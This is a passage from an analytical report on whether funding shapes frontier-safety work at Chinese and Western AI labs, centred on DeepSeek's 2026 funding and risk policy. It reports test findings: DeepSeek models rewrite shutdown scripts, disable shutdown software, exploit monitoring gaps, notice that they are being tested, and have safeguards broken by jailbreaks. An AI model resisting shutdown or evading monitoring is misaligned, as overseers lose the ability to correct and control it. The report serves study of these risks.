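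Even so, DeepSeek compares badly with Zhipu on safety. Both companies got failing overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). A year later the institute described Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research built into its products, while DeepSeek failed again. For most of that year Zhipu was losing several times as much money as DeepSeek. Unlike DeepSeek, Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments.

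### What outside testers found

Private safety work should show up in how a model behaves, and DeepSeek's early models behaved badly. Soon after R1's release, researchers gave the model 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and it refused none of them.

More than a year later, V4-Pro was not much better. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get round its safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on terrorism. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area. FAR.AI ran the tests and published the results on 11 May 2026, about a month before DeepSeek's first outside funding. Safeguards that fail this often suggest that DeepSeek had spent very little effort on making them withstand attack, whatever it had done in private.

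Concordia AI compared version 0813 with its April predecessor and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI, and found it substantially safer than the April version. The June funding came between the April and August releases, so this is the best evidence in DeepSeek's record that money helped improve safety.

Relying on it too heavily would be a mistake, because better refusal training costs little. For a model of R1's size, the chips would cost about $28,000. V4-Pro is larger, and the staff would cost more than the chips, but High-Flyer could have paid for the training at any time. FAR.AI's results, published three months before the new version, gave DeepSeek a more obvious reason to act.

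Concordia AI also found clear limits to the improvement:

- **Attacks on the safeguards.** When testers adapted their attacks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails (extra filters around the model) won back between 18 and 47 of those points, but a downloaded copy runs without them.
- **Hacking and biology.** The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a whole attack on a live target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.
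- **Loss of control.** It had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long. In the tests of shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

Concordia AI says the model often noticed that it was in a test, particularly in well-known tests of this type. A model that recognises a test may act differently from one that believes the situation is real, so the shutdown figures could be too high or too low. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), another Chinese safety group had found a month earlier that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

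### Outside money arrives

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. Jiang reports that it raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, making it worth nearly twice as much as Moonshot. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, which kept him in control.

Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported in October that DeepSeek was raising a second round of at least $12 billion, possibly $15 billion, with Tencent among the backers. Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, puts the round at $15 billion and also names the battery maker CATL as a backer. Fifteen billion dollars is about 100 billion yuan, twice the size of the June round.

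DeepSeek's June funding round alone equalled about 50 years of spending at its 2025 rate. A safety programme at 73 million yuan a year would cost 0.15% of that round annually.

| Date in 2026 | Money | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| April | High-Flyer still pays | V4-Pro comes out without safety results |
| May | Liang presents his plans to investors | FAR.AI breaks V4-Pro's safeguards |
| June | About 50 billion yuan raised | |
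| August | V4-Pro's prices rise | Version 0813 comes out with better safeguards and no published results |
| October | Reports of at least $12 billion more | A Chinese group publishes tests of DeepSeek's latest model |
| November | Details of 31 backers emerge | Concordia AI publishes the assessment DeepSeek paid for |
| December | | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

### The policy of 3 December

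DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from offering the model through a website or API, so a model can be considered safe enough for the API but too dangerous to release for download.

According to Cheng (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, DeepSeek first assesses what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available on that channel reduce the risk enough. Liu Xiaojie explains that the second step matters because a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so poses a different risk from one that is also inclined to.

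DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for each risk area, so a model could be in the top tier for hacking and the bottom tier for biology.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
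| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and the ethics committee's approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis shows a margin of safety below the red lines, which DeepSeek must record internally; committee approval |

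For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that keep working after release. All candidates for open release must also be tested without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, as version 0813 was in part of Concordia AI's assessment.

For each danger, the staff must record how severe and likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the new model adds to existing risk, and how much risk builds up across releases. Tracking this total could reveal the gradual increases in danger that tiers based on rivals' models allow, though the summary apparently sets no limit on it.

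DeepSeek says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It could pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix. The ethics committee oversees this process. Yicai Global reports that the committee may invite outside experts, but its regular members all come from DeepSeek's own teams. The same people who want to ship a model can therefore approve it, and outsiders can't inspect the recorded safety margin.

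The policy would have required little of DeepSeek's flagship. Concordia AI found version 0813 less capable than the best open models in all five areas it tested, which would put it in L1 in all of them. But if V4.1-Flash really was the best open model at cybersecurity in September, it belonged in L2 for that area, and DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval before publishing the weights.

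Cheng reports that DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, including a summary of its safety results, any outside tests and the reasons for the release decision. It should be easy to check whether DeepSeek does this for its next release. DeepSeek has hardly ever published results at launch, as SemiAnalysis defines them, but such a card should count. Liu doubts that companies will stick to voluntary rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek could still keep the summary vague.

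### Whether the money caused the policy

The June round did not make safety work affordable for the first time. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, so he was evidently very rich already, and his contribution alone would pay for the illustrative programme for more than 270 years. A policy document would cost far less, perhaps 750,000 yuan on the earlier estimate. The policy did follow the funding within six months, which is the order the economic explanation predicts, but if DeepSeek could have written it in 2024, more cash is a poor explanation for why it waited until 2026.

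The new investment could also have affected DeepSeek's safety work through the investors themselves. New backers may care about the company's reputation, especially before a share listing, and Tencent had its own reasons to care. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November. There is no public evidence that Tencent or anyone else made safety a condition of investing in DeepSeek. If they did, the effect would have come from their demands, and the same cash from High-Flyer would not have produced it.

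Stronger models are at least as plausible a cause. The policy's tiers depend entirely on how a model compares with the best ones, so a lab that trails the field has little use for the upper two, L2 and L3. By September DeepSeek believed it had the best open model for cybersecurity. It also reported that V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in Deep-SWE, a software engineering test, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus-5. A company that roughly matches a leading American model on a programming test has more reason to think about the upper tiers than it had a year earlier. Zhipu's safety work also grew when its models became good at hacking.

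Concordia AI's shutdown test is a less likely cause of the policy than the dates suggest. The test report came out only about a week before the policy, which is very little time to write 12 pages, clear them with lawyers and managers, and set up a committee. DeepSeek also ordered the test, so the test and the policy look like results of the same earlier decision to take severe risks more seriously, or at least to be seen doing so.

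Regulation is the clearest influence on the text of DeepSeek's policy. China's rules on ethics review in science, in force since December 2023, call for committees of at least seven members with a chair, and DeepSeek set up its own committee this way. The policy's risk areas seem to come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which names four "systemic risks": loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's policy uses the same term in its title and covers nearly the same four areas. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking the rules that underlie the code. DeepSeek has not said that it wrote the policy to satisfy EU regulators, but a company that wants to sell in Europe would need a very similar one.

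Beijing was also paying more attention to AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. In October the government proposed export controls that could reach open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was still letting models leave the country while making clear that it could stop them. DeepSeek's reputation rests on open weights, so it made sense for the company to have a documented procedure for deciding which ones to publish. DeepSeek's policy includes a fairly long defense of open release.

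On this evidence, cash played a small role. It may have helped pay for Concordia AI's assessment and for the staff who will run the new procedure. But regulation and stronger models better explain the policy's timing and contents, and both would have put pressure on DeepSeek even if High-Flyer had kept paying for everything.

### Chips and staff as the real limits

The main objection to using the lab as a test is that High-Flyer's money didn't end DeepSeek's shortage of chips. Liang said in 2024 that he lacked chips rather than money. If he was right, DeepSeek's record is what the economic explanation predicts. The company was trying to match labs with many times its compute, so any chip-hours spent on safety could have gone to that effort instead, and it couldn't legally buy more of the best chips.

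This objection is convincing for some safety research. Repeating V3's training run with a different method, to see whether the change made the model more deceptive, would have used all 2,048 chips for nearly two months, and no lab in DeepSeek's position would do that. But comparing five training methods on much smaller models would have taken about 140,000 chip-hours, or almost three days on the whole cluster, which is a real but bearable sacrifice.

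The scarce-compute explanation is much less convincing for basic tests. The set of dangerous-capability evaluations estimated earlier takes about 8,400 chip-hours on a model of R1's size, so V3's training cluster could have run it in about four hours. High-Flyer's older A100s would have taken longer, but they were also less useful for training the next flagship model. DeepSeek moved some of its servers from serving users to research every night. Those servers could have run the tests in a few nights, and the results would have been ready before launch if DeepSeek had planned for them.

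Staffing may have limited DeepSeek's safety work more than money did. Press accounts in early 2025 put the company at around 200 people. Twenty safety specialists would have been a tenth of the company, compared with 3% of Zhipu's research and development staff, and Liang liked having a small, dense team. Asking ten good engineers to build hacking tests would have noticeably slowed the next model. More money would have solved this problem only slowly, because experts in these tests are scarce in China and take time to recruit.

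But DeepSeek did not need to employ the testers. Concordia AI designed and ran its whole assessment through the API, without access to the model's inner workings, so DeepSeek's engineers had little to do. The company could have commissioned something similar for R1 or the first version of V4-Pro. Testing before launch would have been harder because DeepSeek would have had to share an unreleased model. Outside tests can't replace safety research inside the lab, but they would have given DeepSeek results to publish.

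A shortage of chips and people is therefore a fair excuse for DeepSeek doing little of the most demanding safety research, but not for the absence of ordinary test results at four launches out of five. Those tests would have taken hours of its cluster's time, and a contractor could have done most of the work. Liang had the money for them throughout and chose to spend it on making the models more intelligent.

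## Cash-rich technology giants compared with start-ups

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu allow a broader test of the economic explanation than DeepSeek, which is a single company with an unusual founder. The four face the same government, content rules and American chip controls as the start-ups but make large profits from other businesses. If a lack of money keeps Chinese labs from doing frontier-safety work, these four should do clearly more of it than the start-ups, but judging by what they publish, they do less.

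### What the giants earn and spend

The table gives figures in billions of yuan. It uses 2024 profits because the price war began that year and SemiAnalysis's count of safety results covers that year. Alibaba's profit is for the year to March 2025. ByteDance is private, so its figures come from press reports.

| Company | Profit in 2024 | Cash | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 129 | 475 in June 2026 | 118 of capital spending, April to September 2026 |
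| Tencent | 194 | 102 after subtracting debt, September 2025 | 77 of capital spending in 2024 |
| ByteDance | About 240 | Unpublished | A plan to spend 160 in 2026 |
| Baidu | 24 | 296 in September 2025, including investments | More than 100 on AI since March 2023 |

The illustrative safety programme for a start-up of Zhipu's size would cost 73 million yuan a year. That is 0.3% of Baidu's 2024 profit and less than 0.06% of each of the others'. A giant has more models to test and would need a bigger programme, but even one ten times as large would have cost only 3% of Baidu's profit and less than 0.6% of each of the others'.

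Alibaba's latest accounts show tighter finances than these figures suggest. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports a net profit of 64.5 billion yuan for July to September 2026, much of it from a rise in the value of Alibaba's shareholdings. Alibaba's own adjusted figure is 19.9 billion. In the same three months it spent 50.5 billion on capital projects, mostly computing capacity, and its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion.

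Alibaba Group's cash and liquid investments also fell, from 520.8 billion yuan at the end of March 2026 to 474.5 billion three months later, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). At that rate the money would last about two and a half years, not much longer than the 27 months of cash Zhipu had in late 2025. In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for more AI investment.

Alibaba's situation is only partly like Zhipu's. Alibaba is running down its cash because it is building data centres. It could build fewer and still have a profitable shopping business, whereas Zhipu has no such business to support it.

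### The count by company

SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results, which put the nine developers at 3.6% overall, looks quite different once the companies are separated.

| Developer | Releases | With a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| All four giants | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
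| All five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |

Of the start-ups' 317 releases, 20 (6.3%) have a published result, about three times the giants' share of 11 in 540 (2.0%). If releases were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 500 tries. Without Alibaba, the giants' share falls to 4 in 302 (1.3%).

Releases are far from independent, though, because developers issue many variants of one model and may test only the main one. Alibaba issues more variants than most. The giants averaged 135 releases each and the start-ups 63, so the giants' shares would look worse even if every company had tested the same number of models. The start-ups published an average of 4 results each and the giants 2.75, a much smaller difference than the one between their shares.

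How many of the giants' releases would have to be minor variants for the gap to disappear? Eleven results are 6.3% of about 174 releases, so the answer is 366 of the 540, assuming that the start-ups issued no variants at all. For Alibaba alone it is 127 of 238, which is quite believable. For the other three it is 239 of 302, or 79%, which is hard to believe when the start-ups issue variants as well. (The same sum applies to releases from 2021 and 2022, before most of the start-ups existed. There can't have been 366 of those.)

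The count is therefore a weak basis for ranking companies, and it doesn't establish that start-ups are three times as careful as giants. But if the economic explanation were right, the giants would be clearly ahead, and only a very odd pattern of variants could hide a large lead.

### Flagship models only

Counting flagship models would avoid most of this trouble, but there is little evidence to base a count on. In Stanford HAI's comparison of four open model families, two of the three start-ups had published some safety results and Alibaba, the only giant, had not.

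The SemiAnalysis totals also limit how many flagship models each company can have published results for. If every developer had released a new flagship every six months from the start of 2023, each would have released seven by the middle of 2026. Tencent and Baidu could each have published results for at most one of their seven, ByteDance for at most two, and the start-ups together for at most 20 of 35. Alibaba could have published results for anywhere from none to all seven, depending on which of its models the results belong to. Counting only flagships might therefore make Alibaba's record look better, but it couldn't do much for Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance.

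Outside testing of the most recent flagships differs little between the giants and the start-ups. By early December 2026, at least three of the nine labs had a current flagship with published outside tests for severe risks. They were two of the five start-ups, Zhipu (GLM-5.3) and DeepSeek (V4-Pro), and one of the four giants, Tencent (Hy4).

### What the giants do under the name of safety

The giants do spend money on safety in the broad sense, but most of the work they show is on content safety or ordinary computer security.

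Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all sell content moderation through their cloud businesses, to customers who must keep illegal or politically sensitive material off their own services. In September 2025 Alibaba also released Qwen3Guard, a set of small "guard models" that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and flag unsafe ones. Its categories include violence, sexual content, personal data, politically sensitive topics and illegal acts such as hacking. A guard model can block an open request for help with an attack, so it has some value against severe misuse. But it does not measure whether the chatbot itself could help a novice make a pathogen, and someone who downloads Qwen can leave the guard model out.

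Tencent is strong in security. Its researchers became known in 2016 for taking control of Tesla cars remotely, and it has published a free tool, AI-Infra-Guard, that scans AI systems for known software flaws. This work protects the systems that run a model from outsiders, but the same kind of engineer could also investigate whether the model itself could attack someone else's system. A shortage of specialists is therefore a weaker excuse at Tencent than at a start-up, at least for hacking tests. This doesn't apply to biology tests, because Tencent's games and payments businesses don't need people who know how to culture a virus.

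*Trustworthy LLMs*, a long survey that ByteDance researchers published in 2023, was early by Chinese standards. It lists many things a developer should check, including misuse for cyberattacks and propaganda. ByteDance has published results for only two of 120 releases, so it evidently did not make a habit of reporting such checks.

Ant Group, the payments company in which Alibaba owns about a third, has also tested models. According to ChinAI, Ant and CAICT, a state institute, examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. The testers called this a new type of content security risk. Ant is a rich company and R1 was one of China's strongest models, but the finding the testers reported was about content.

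All of this work has some value, and some of it overlaps with frontier-safety work. But the giants fairly consistently put effort into the kinds of safety that the state requires, that cloud customers buy or that protect their own systems.

Extra money might also show in better refusals, even without published documents. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives results from Holistic AI, a company that sells testing software. The first column is the share of answers that Holistic AI judged safe, and the second is the share of jailbreak attempts that failed.

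| Model | Developer | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Start-up | Over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | Start-up | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | Moonshot, a start-up | 81% | 42% |

Alibaba's two models differ by 52 percentage points in resisting jailbreaks and span most of the range between the best and worst start-ups. Both are fairly small, and its flagship might have done better. The test also measured refusals, which are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Still, there is no sign that Alibaba's money gave it an advantage. MiniMax, which told its investors nothing about safety testing, did as well as the best American model in the comparison, so a company's documents can differ from how its models behave.

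### Whether the AI unit sees the group's money

A manager at Alibaba's lab can't spend the group's 475 billion yuan. Since mid-2026 Alibaba has reported its model lab and the Qwen apps as a separate segment, which looks rather like a start-up. From July to September it took in 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, three times its loss a year earlier. According to 饶, Alibaba attributed the larger loss to increased investment in AI and the higher cost of running the Qwen app. The lab depends on headquarters as Zhipu depends on its investors, and headquarters presumably wants growth in return.

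That qualifies the phrase "cash-rich", but it matters less for safety once the sums are compared. The segment's revenue and loss imply that it spent about 14.9 billion yuan in three months. The start-up-sized safety programme would cost 18 million yuan over the same period, or 0.12% of that spending, and a programme ten times as large would cost 1.2%. The segment's quarterly loss had just shrunk by 3.4 billion yuan, from 13.9 billion in the spring, and that reduction alone would pay for the smaller programme for 46 years. The segment could therefore easily afford a safety team if someone senior wanted one.

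Charles and colleagues found that cash from a sister mine made American metal mines safer, but the count shows no similar benefit from the cash generated by Alibaba's e-commerce or Tencent's games. One possible reason is that mining companies already had safety staff who could use the extra cash, while an AI lab without a frontier-safety team has nobody to ask for it.

Two percent of the segment's costs is about 1.2 billion yuan a year, so it could run every basic evaluation and still spend only a small share of its costs on safety. But the size of those costs can't explain missing evaluation results.

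### Tests that outsiders cannot see

The giants may test more than they publish, and there is some evidence of this for Alibaba. Nine of the 15 models in CAICT's July 2025 assessment were Qwen models, according to ChinAI. Only four of the 15 were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk, though readers can't learn which ones.

Adding these assessments to the count narrows the gap. If none of the 15 models already had a published result, the giants would go from 11 tested releases to 20, or 3.7% of their releases, and the start-ups from 20 to 26, or 8.2%. The start-ups' share would still be about twice the giants'.

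Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu could have tested dozens of models without anyone knowing, a point China Economic Review makes about the companies generally. A big company with lawyers and established security teams is perhaps more likely than a start-up to run a test and keep the result private. If so, the economic explanation would explain little about the giants, because they would already have paid for the tests and would only have to decide to publish the results.

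### Chips that serve users and rivals

The giants' best defence is Lin Junyang's complaint that daily demand took up most of Alibaba's compute, a shortage that money did not solve. In November 2025 Alibaba's managers said their plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years might be too small and cited supply constraints, according to an AI-generated summary of the earnings call published by MarketBeat (2025). The same month, Tencent said its capital spending for the year would fall short of its plans because it could not get enough AI chips.

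The shortage has since become harder to solve with money. 饶 reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects changing rules on compute around the world to affect its data centres, and that the company may lower both its long-term capacity target and its total investment. A company in this position can have money that it can't spend on chips. It could hire safety researchers instead, but they would be competing with everyone else for the same machines.

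Wu also said that Alibaba expects to recover its investment in AI computing within three years. At that rate, reserving one per cent of the 380 billion yuan plan for safety research, or 3.8 billion yuan of equipment, would mean giving up roughly 1.3 billion yuan a year. That is more than 40 times the pay of a 20-person team, so chips would be the main expense of a serious frontier-safety programme at a technology giant.

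Some of those chips go to competitors. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* notes that start-ups can rent computing capacity from Alibaba and ByteDance, and cites a Moonshot job advertisement for someone to procure it. Renting chips to other AI labs is a legitimate business, but it is also a choice about how to use them. Alibaba and ByteDance could keep a few for safety testing without turning away any users of their own apps.

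Basic tests would need only a few chips. The set of dangerous-capability evaluations estimated earlier at 8,400 chip-hours would take six weeks on one eight-chip server, which would cost about 120,000 yuan to rent. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba spent that much on capital projects roughly every 20 seconds. A larger model or longer hacking tasks could make the evaluations a hundred times more expensive, which would equal about half an hour of Alibaba's capital spending.

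### Reasons for a large company to stay silent

A listed company has to consider how a safety result will look to shareholders, journalists and officials. A report that Qwen can help with a cyberattack could harm Alibaba's unrelated shopping business, whereas DeepSeek has no other business to protect.

Alibaba and Tencent have a further reason to be careful about what they publish. Asia Society found in Shanghai that both were lobbying to get off American sanctions and risk lists that they consider unjustified. Publishing their models' hacking scores could hurt that effort, but evidence of good safeguards might help it, so the overall effect is unclear.

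Being listed on the stock market explains little of the silence. ByteDance has never listed its shares, yet it published results for a smaller fraction of its releases than Alibaba did. Zhipu listed in January 2026, and its safety reporting improved afterwards. All four giants have a large consumer business to protect, which is a more plausible reason for silence. That reason is economic in a sense, but it is unrelated to price wars, thin margins or scarce compute, and it would get stronger as a company grew richer.

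### The version that survives

Like DeepSeek, the technology giants can afford frontier-safety work, but a start-up between funding rounds might not be able to.

Scarce chips are still a reasonable explanation for why a company like Alibaba doesn't run large safety experiments, but not for why test results are missing for its flagship models.

Fear of being overtaken fits the record about as well at the giants as at the start-ups, since all of them have close rivals.

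The economic explanation that fits best is that frontier safety earns no revenue. If so, rich companies should lead only in safety work that customers or regulators reward, and the giants' moderation services, guard models and security labs are mostly work of that kind. People who spoke to Asia Society said that labs already find the government's rules burdensome and give little attention to chemical or biological misuse. The lack of revenue does not explain why the giants might do less than the start-ups, but the giants' wish to protect their other businesses and the number of model variants they release could.

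Tencent's own history supports the same point. The company was rich throughout the period SemiAnalysis covered, but it published a safety result for only one of its 133 releases. Two months after the count ended, it released Hy4 with a full system card and outside tests. It could have afforded a system card like that for any of the 132 earlier releases that had no safety result.

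## Whether well-funded Western labs give safety a larger share

The leading American labs publish far more frontier-safety work than any Chinese developer, and they are far richer. Larger budgets alone could produce that difference, so testing the economic explanation requires checking whether richer labs also spend a larger share of their budgets on safety.

Few published figures show what share of its resources a lab devotes to safety, since papers and grants indicate only how much safety work it does in total. The table shows what is known about five American and three Chinese labs. The grants and Zhipu's staff figure come from evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered for its July 2026 index of AI companies.

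| Lab | Compute for safety | Safety staff | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 | No known figure | Paid fellowships; API credits, usually $1,000 each |
| OpenAI | 20% pledged in 2023; reportedly 1–2% delivered to one team | About 16 in August 2024, by a former researcher's count | $7.5 million to a fund set up by a British government institute |
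| Google DeepMind | No known figure | No known figure | $5–15 million a year |
| Meta | No known figure | No known figure | No grants found |
| xAI | No known figure | No known figure | No grants found |
| Zhipu | No known figure | 10 or more | No grants found |
| Alibaba | No known figure | No known figure | No grants found |
| DeepSeek | No known figure | No known figure | No grants found |

None of the eight is known to have published its total spending on safety.

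### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for superalignment, its name for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

By several accounts, the team got much less. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its compute never came close to 20%. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker report that the team got about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Some of these people may have left on bad terms, but the two reports are consistent.

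The terms of the pledge were vague. One person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute that year and doubled its total every year, the two readings would give these shares:

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
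|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI could thus have kept a promise that sounded like a fifth of its resources while giving the team less than 1% of them in the promise's last year. But the team lasted only about ten months, so on the more lenient reading it should have had about 5%, unless OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later.

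OpenAI later told US senators that its commitment was to AI safety in general, not to the superalignment team. If so, the team's 1–2% is only part of the total, and the rest could include work on everyday product safety. OpenAI has not published a figure that would settle this.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded it into its wider research. A later Fortune article (2024) quotes Leike as writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and names eight more people who left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. OpenAI had more than 1,000 employees by then, so 16 would be less than 2% of its staff.

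OpenAI was well funded when it turned down the team's requests. Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in it six months before the pledge. The refusals fit the opportunity-cost version of the economic explanation, in which managers see more value in using chips for other work. Chinese labs have fewer chips, but managers at OpenAI, one of the world's best-supplied labs, apparently made the same choice.

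In 2026 OpenAI discloses much more about what its safety staff do than about how many there are. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time staff. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability, but gave no number. (When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, according to Tech Brew, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing.")

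Some of OpenAI's safety work must use a lot of compute. It told the institute that one of its most capable reasoning models, set to the highest reasoning effort, reviews everything its standard internal coding agents do. A count of papers or grants includes neither this work nor money from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. AI resilience, which includes independent testing and safety research, is a core focus, but the Foundation also funds work on health, and there is no known figure for how much goes to safety.

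Zhipu was the only company to give the institute a staff number, reporting ten or more technical staff in its safety centre. That is at least 1% of the 981 people it employed in June 2026. These staff work on product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, whereas Kokotajlo was counting people who studied the long-term risks of advanced AI, so the two numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. But they aren't evidence that the share of staff working on safety was many times larger at OpenAI than at Zhipu.

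### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published the best recent figure for safety's share, an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, how well they oversee AI agents and how much of their research AI does by itself.

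One week is a short sample, and a large training run that started or stopped that week could have changed the share substantially. Anthropic also chose what to count as safety work. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company, which would make later figures more reliable.

At Zhipu's early-2026 rate, 6% of its research compute would cost about 200 million yuan a year, more than twice the cost of the illustrative safety programme. If Anthropic's week was typical, the company gives safety a larger share than a basic programme would require at Zhipu. But Zhipu's actual share is unknown, so nobody can say how much larger Anthropic's is.

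The absolute gap in safety spending is easier to estimate. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, Anthropic's safety compute alone would have cost about 30% as much as all the compute the two Chinese companies used. No start-up in Beijing or Shanghai could match that, even if its managers cared a great deal about safety.

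Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, but a November filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before listing its shares, is the obvious place to look for a safety budget. According to its cover pages, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to choose most of the board. This structure gives managers more legal room to spend on safety than managers of an ordinary company have, but doesn't require them to spend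 any particular share.

None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing is a figure for safety spending or staff. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) names solving the technical problems of AI safety as its first goal, but its foreword measures progress by results, such as more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers found with its models. Without a figure for the safety budget, 6% of research compute can't be converted into a share of research spending, which also includes staff pay.

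The filing also fits the racing version of the economic explanation. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, but in Mowshowitz's reading it still expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and it won't slow down alone.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate research budget for it, so the share of its money that goes to safety is unknown, as are the shares of its staff and compute. Its fund for outside safety researchers pays out $5 million to $15 million a year. Even $15 million is a tiny fraction of Alphabet's profit, but grants are only a small part of what a lab with its own safety researchers spends on safety.

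Google DeepMind has gradually weakened its pledge to pause. In the first version of its safety framework, it said it would pause development or deployment if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. The second version said only that it might, and the current one makes no such promise, according to the Future of Life Institute. Alphabet's profits grew over the same period, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason.

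Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024. The institute's reviewers praised Meta's description of how severe harm could happen and noted that it pays outsiders to report flaws linked to catastrophic risks. Meta also gave outside evaluators early access to several versions of its Muse Spark model. But the institute found no grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers, and Meta gave no headcount for the safety teams it named in the survey. Meta's earlier framework required it to stop work on a model that reached the most dangerous level, while the current one allows development to continue with safeguards.

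xAI had money too. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it the following month. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no support for outside safety research. xAI had written a risk framework with numerical thresholds for some dangers, which Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not done by June 2026. However, it had no procedure linking those thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. It had done the part that costs least.

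### Safety papers by company

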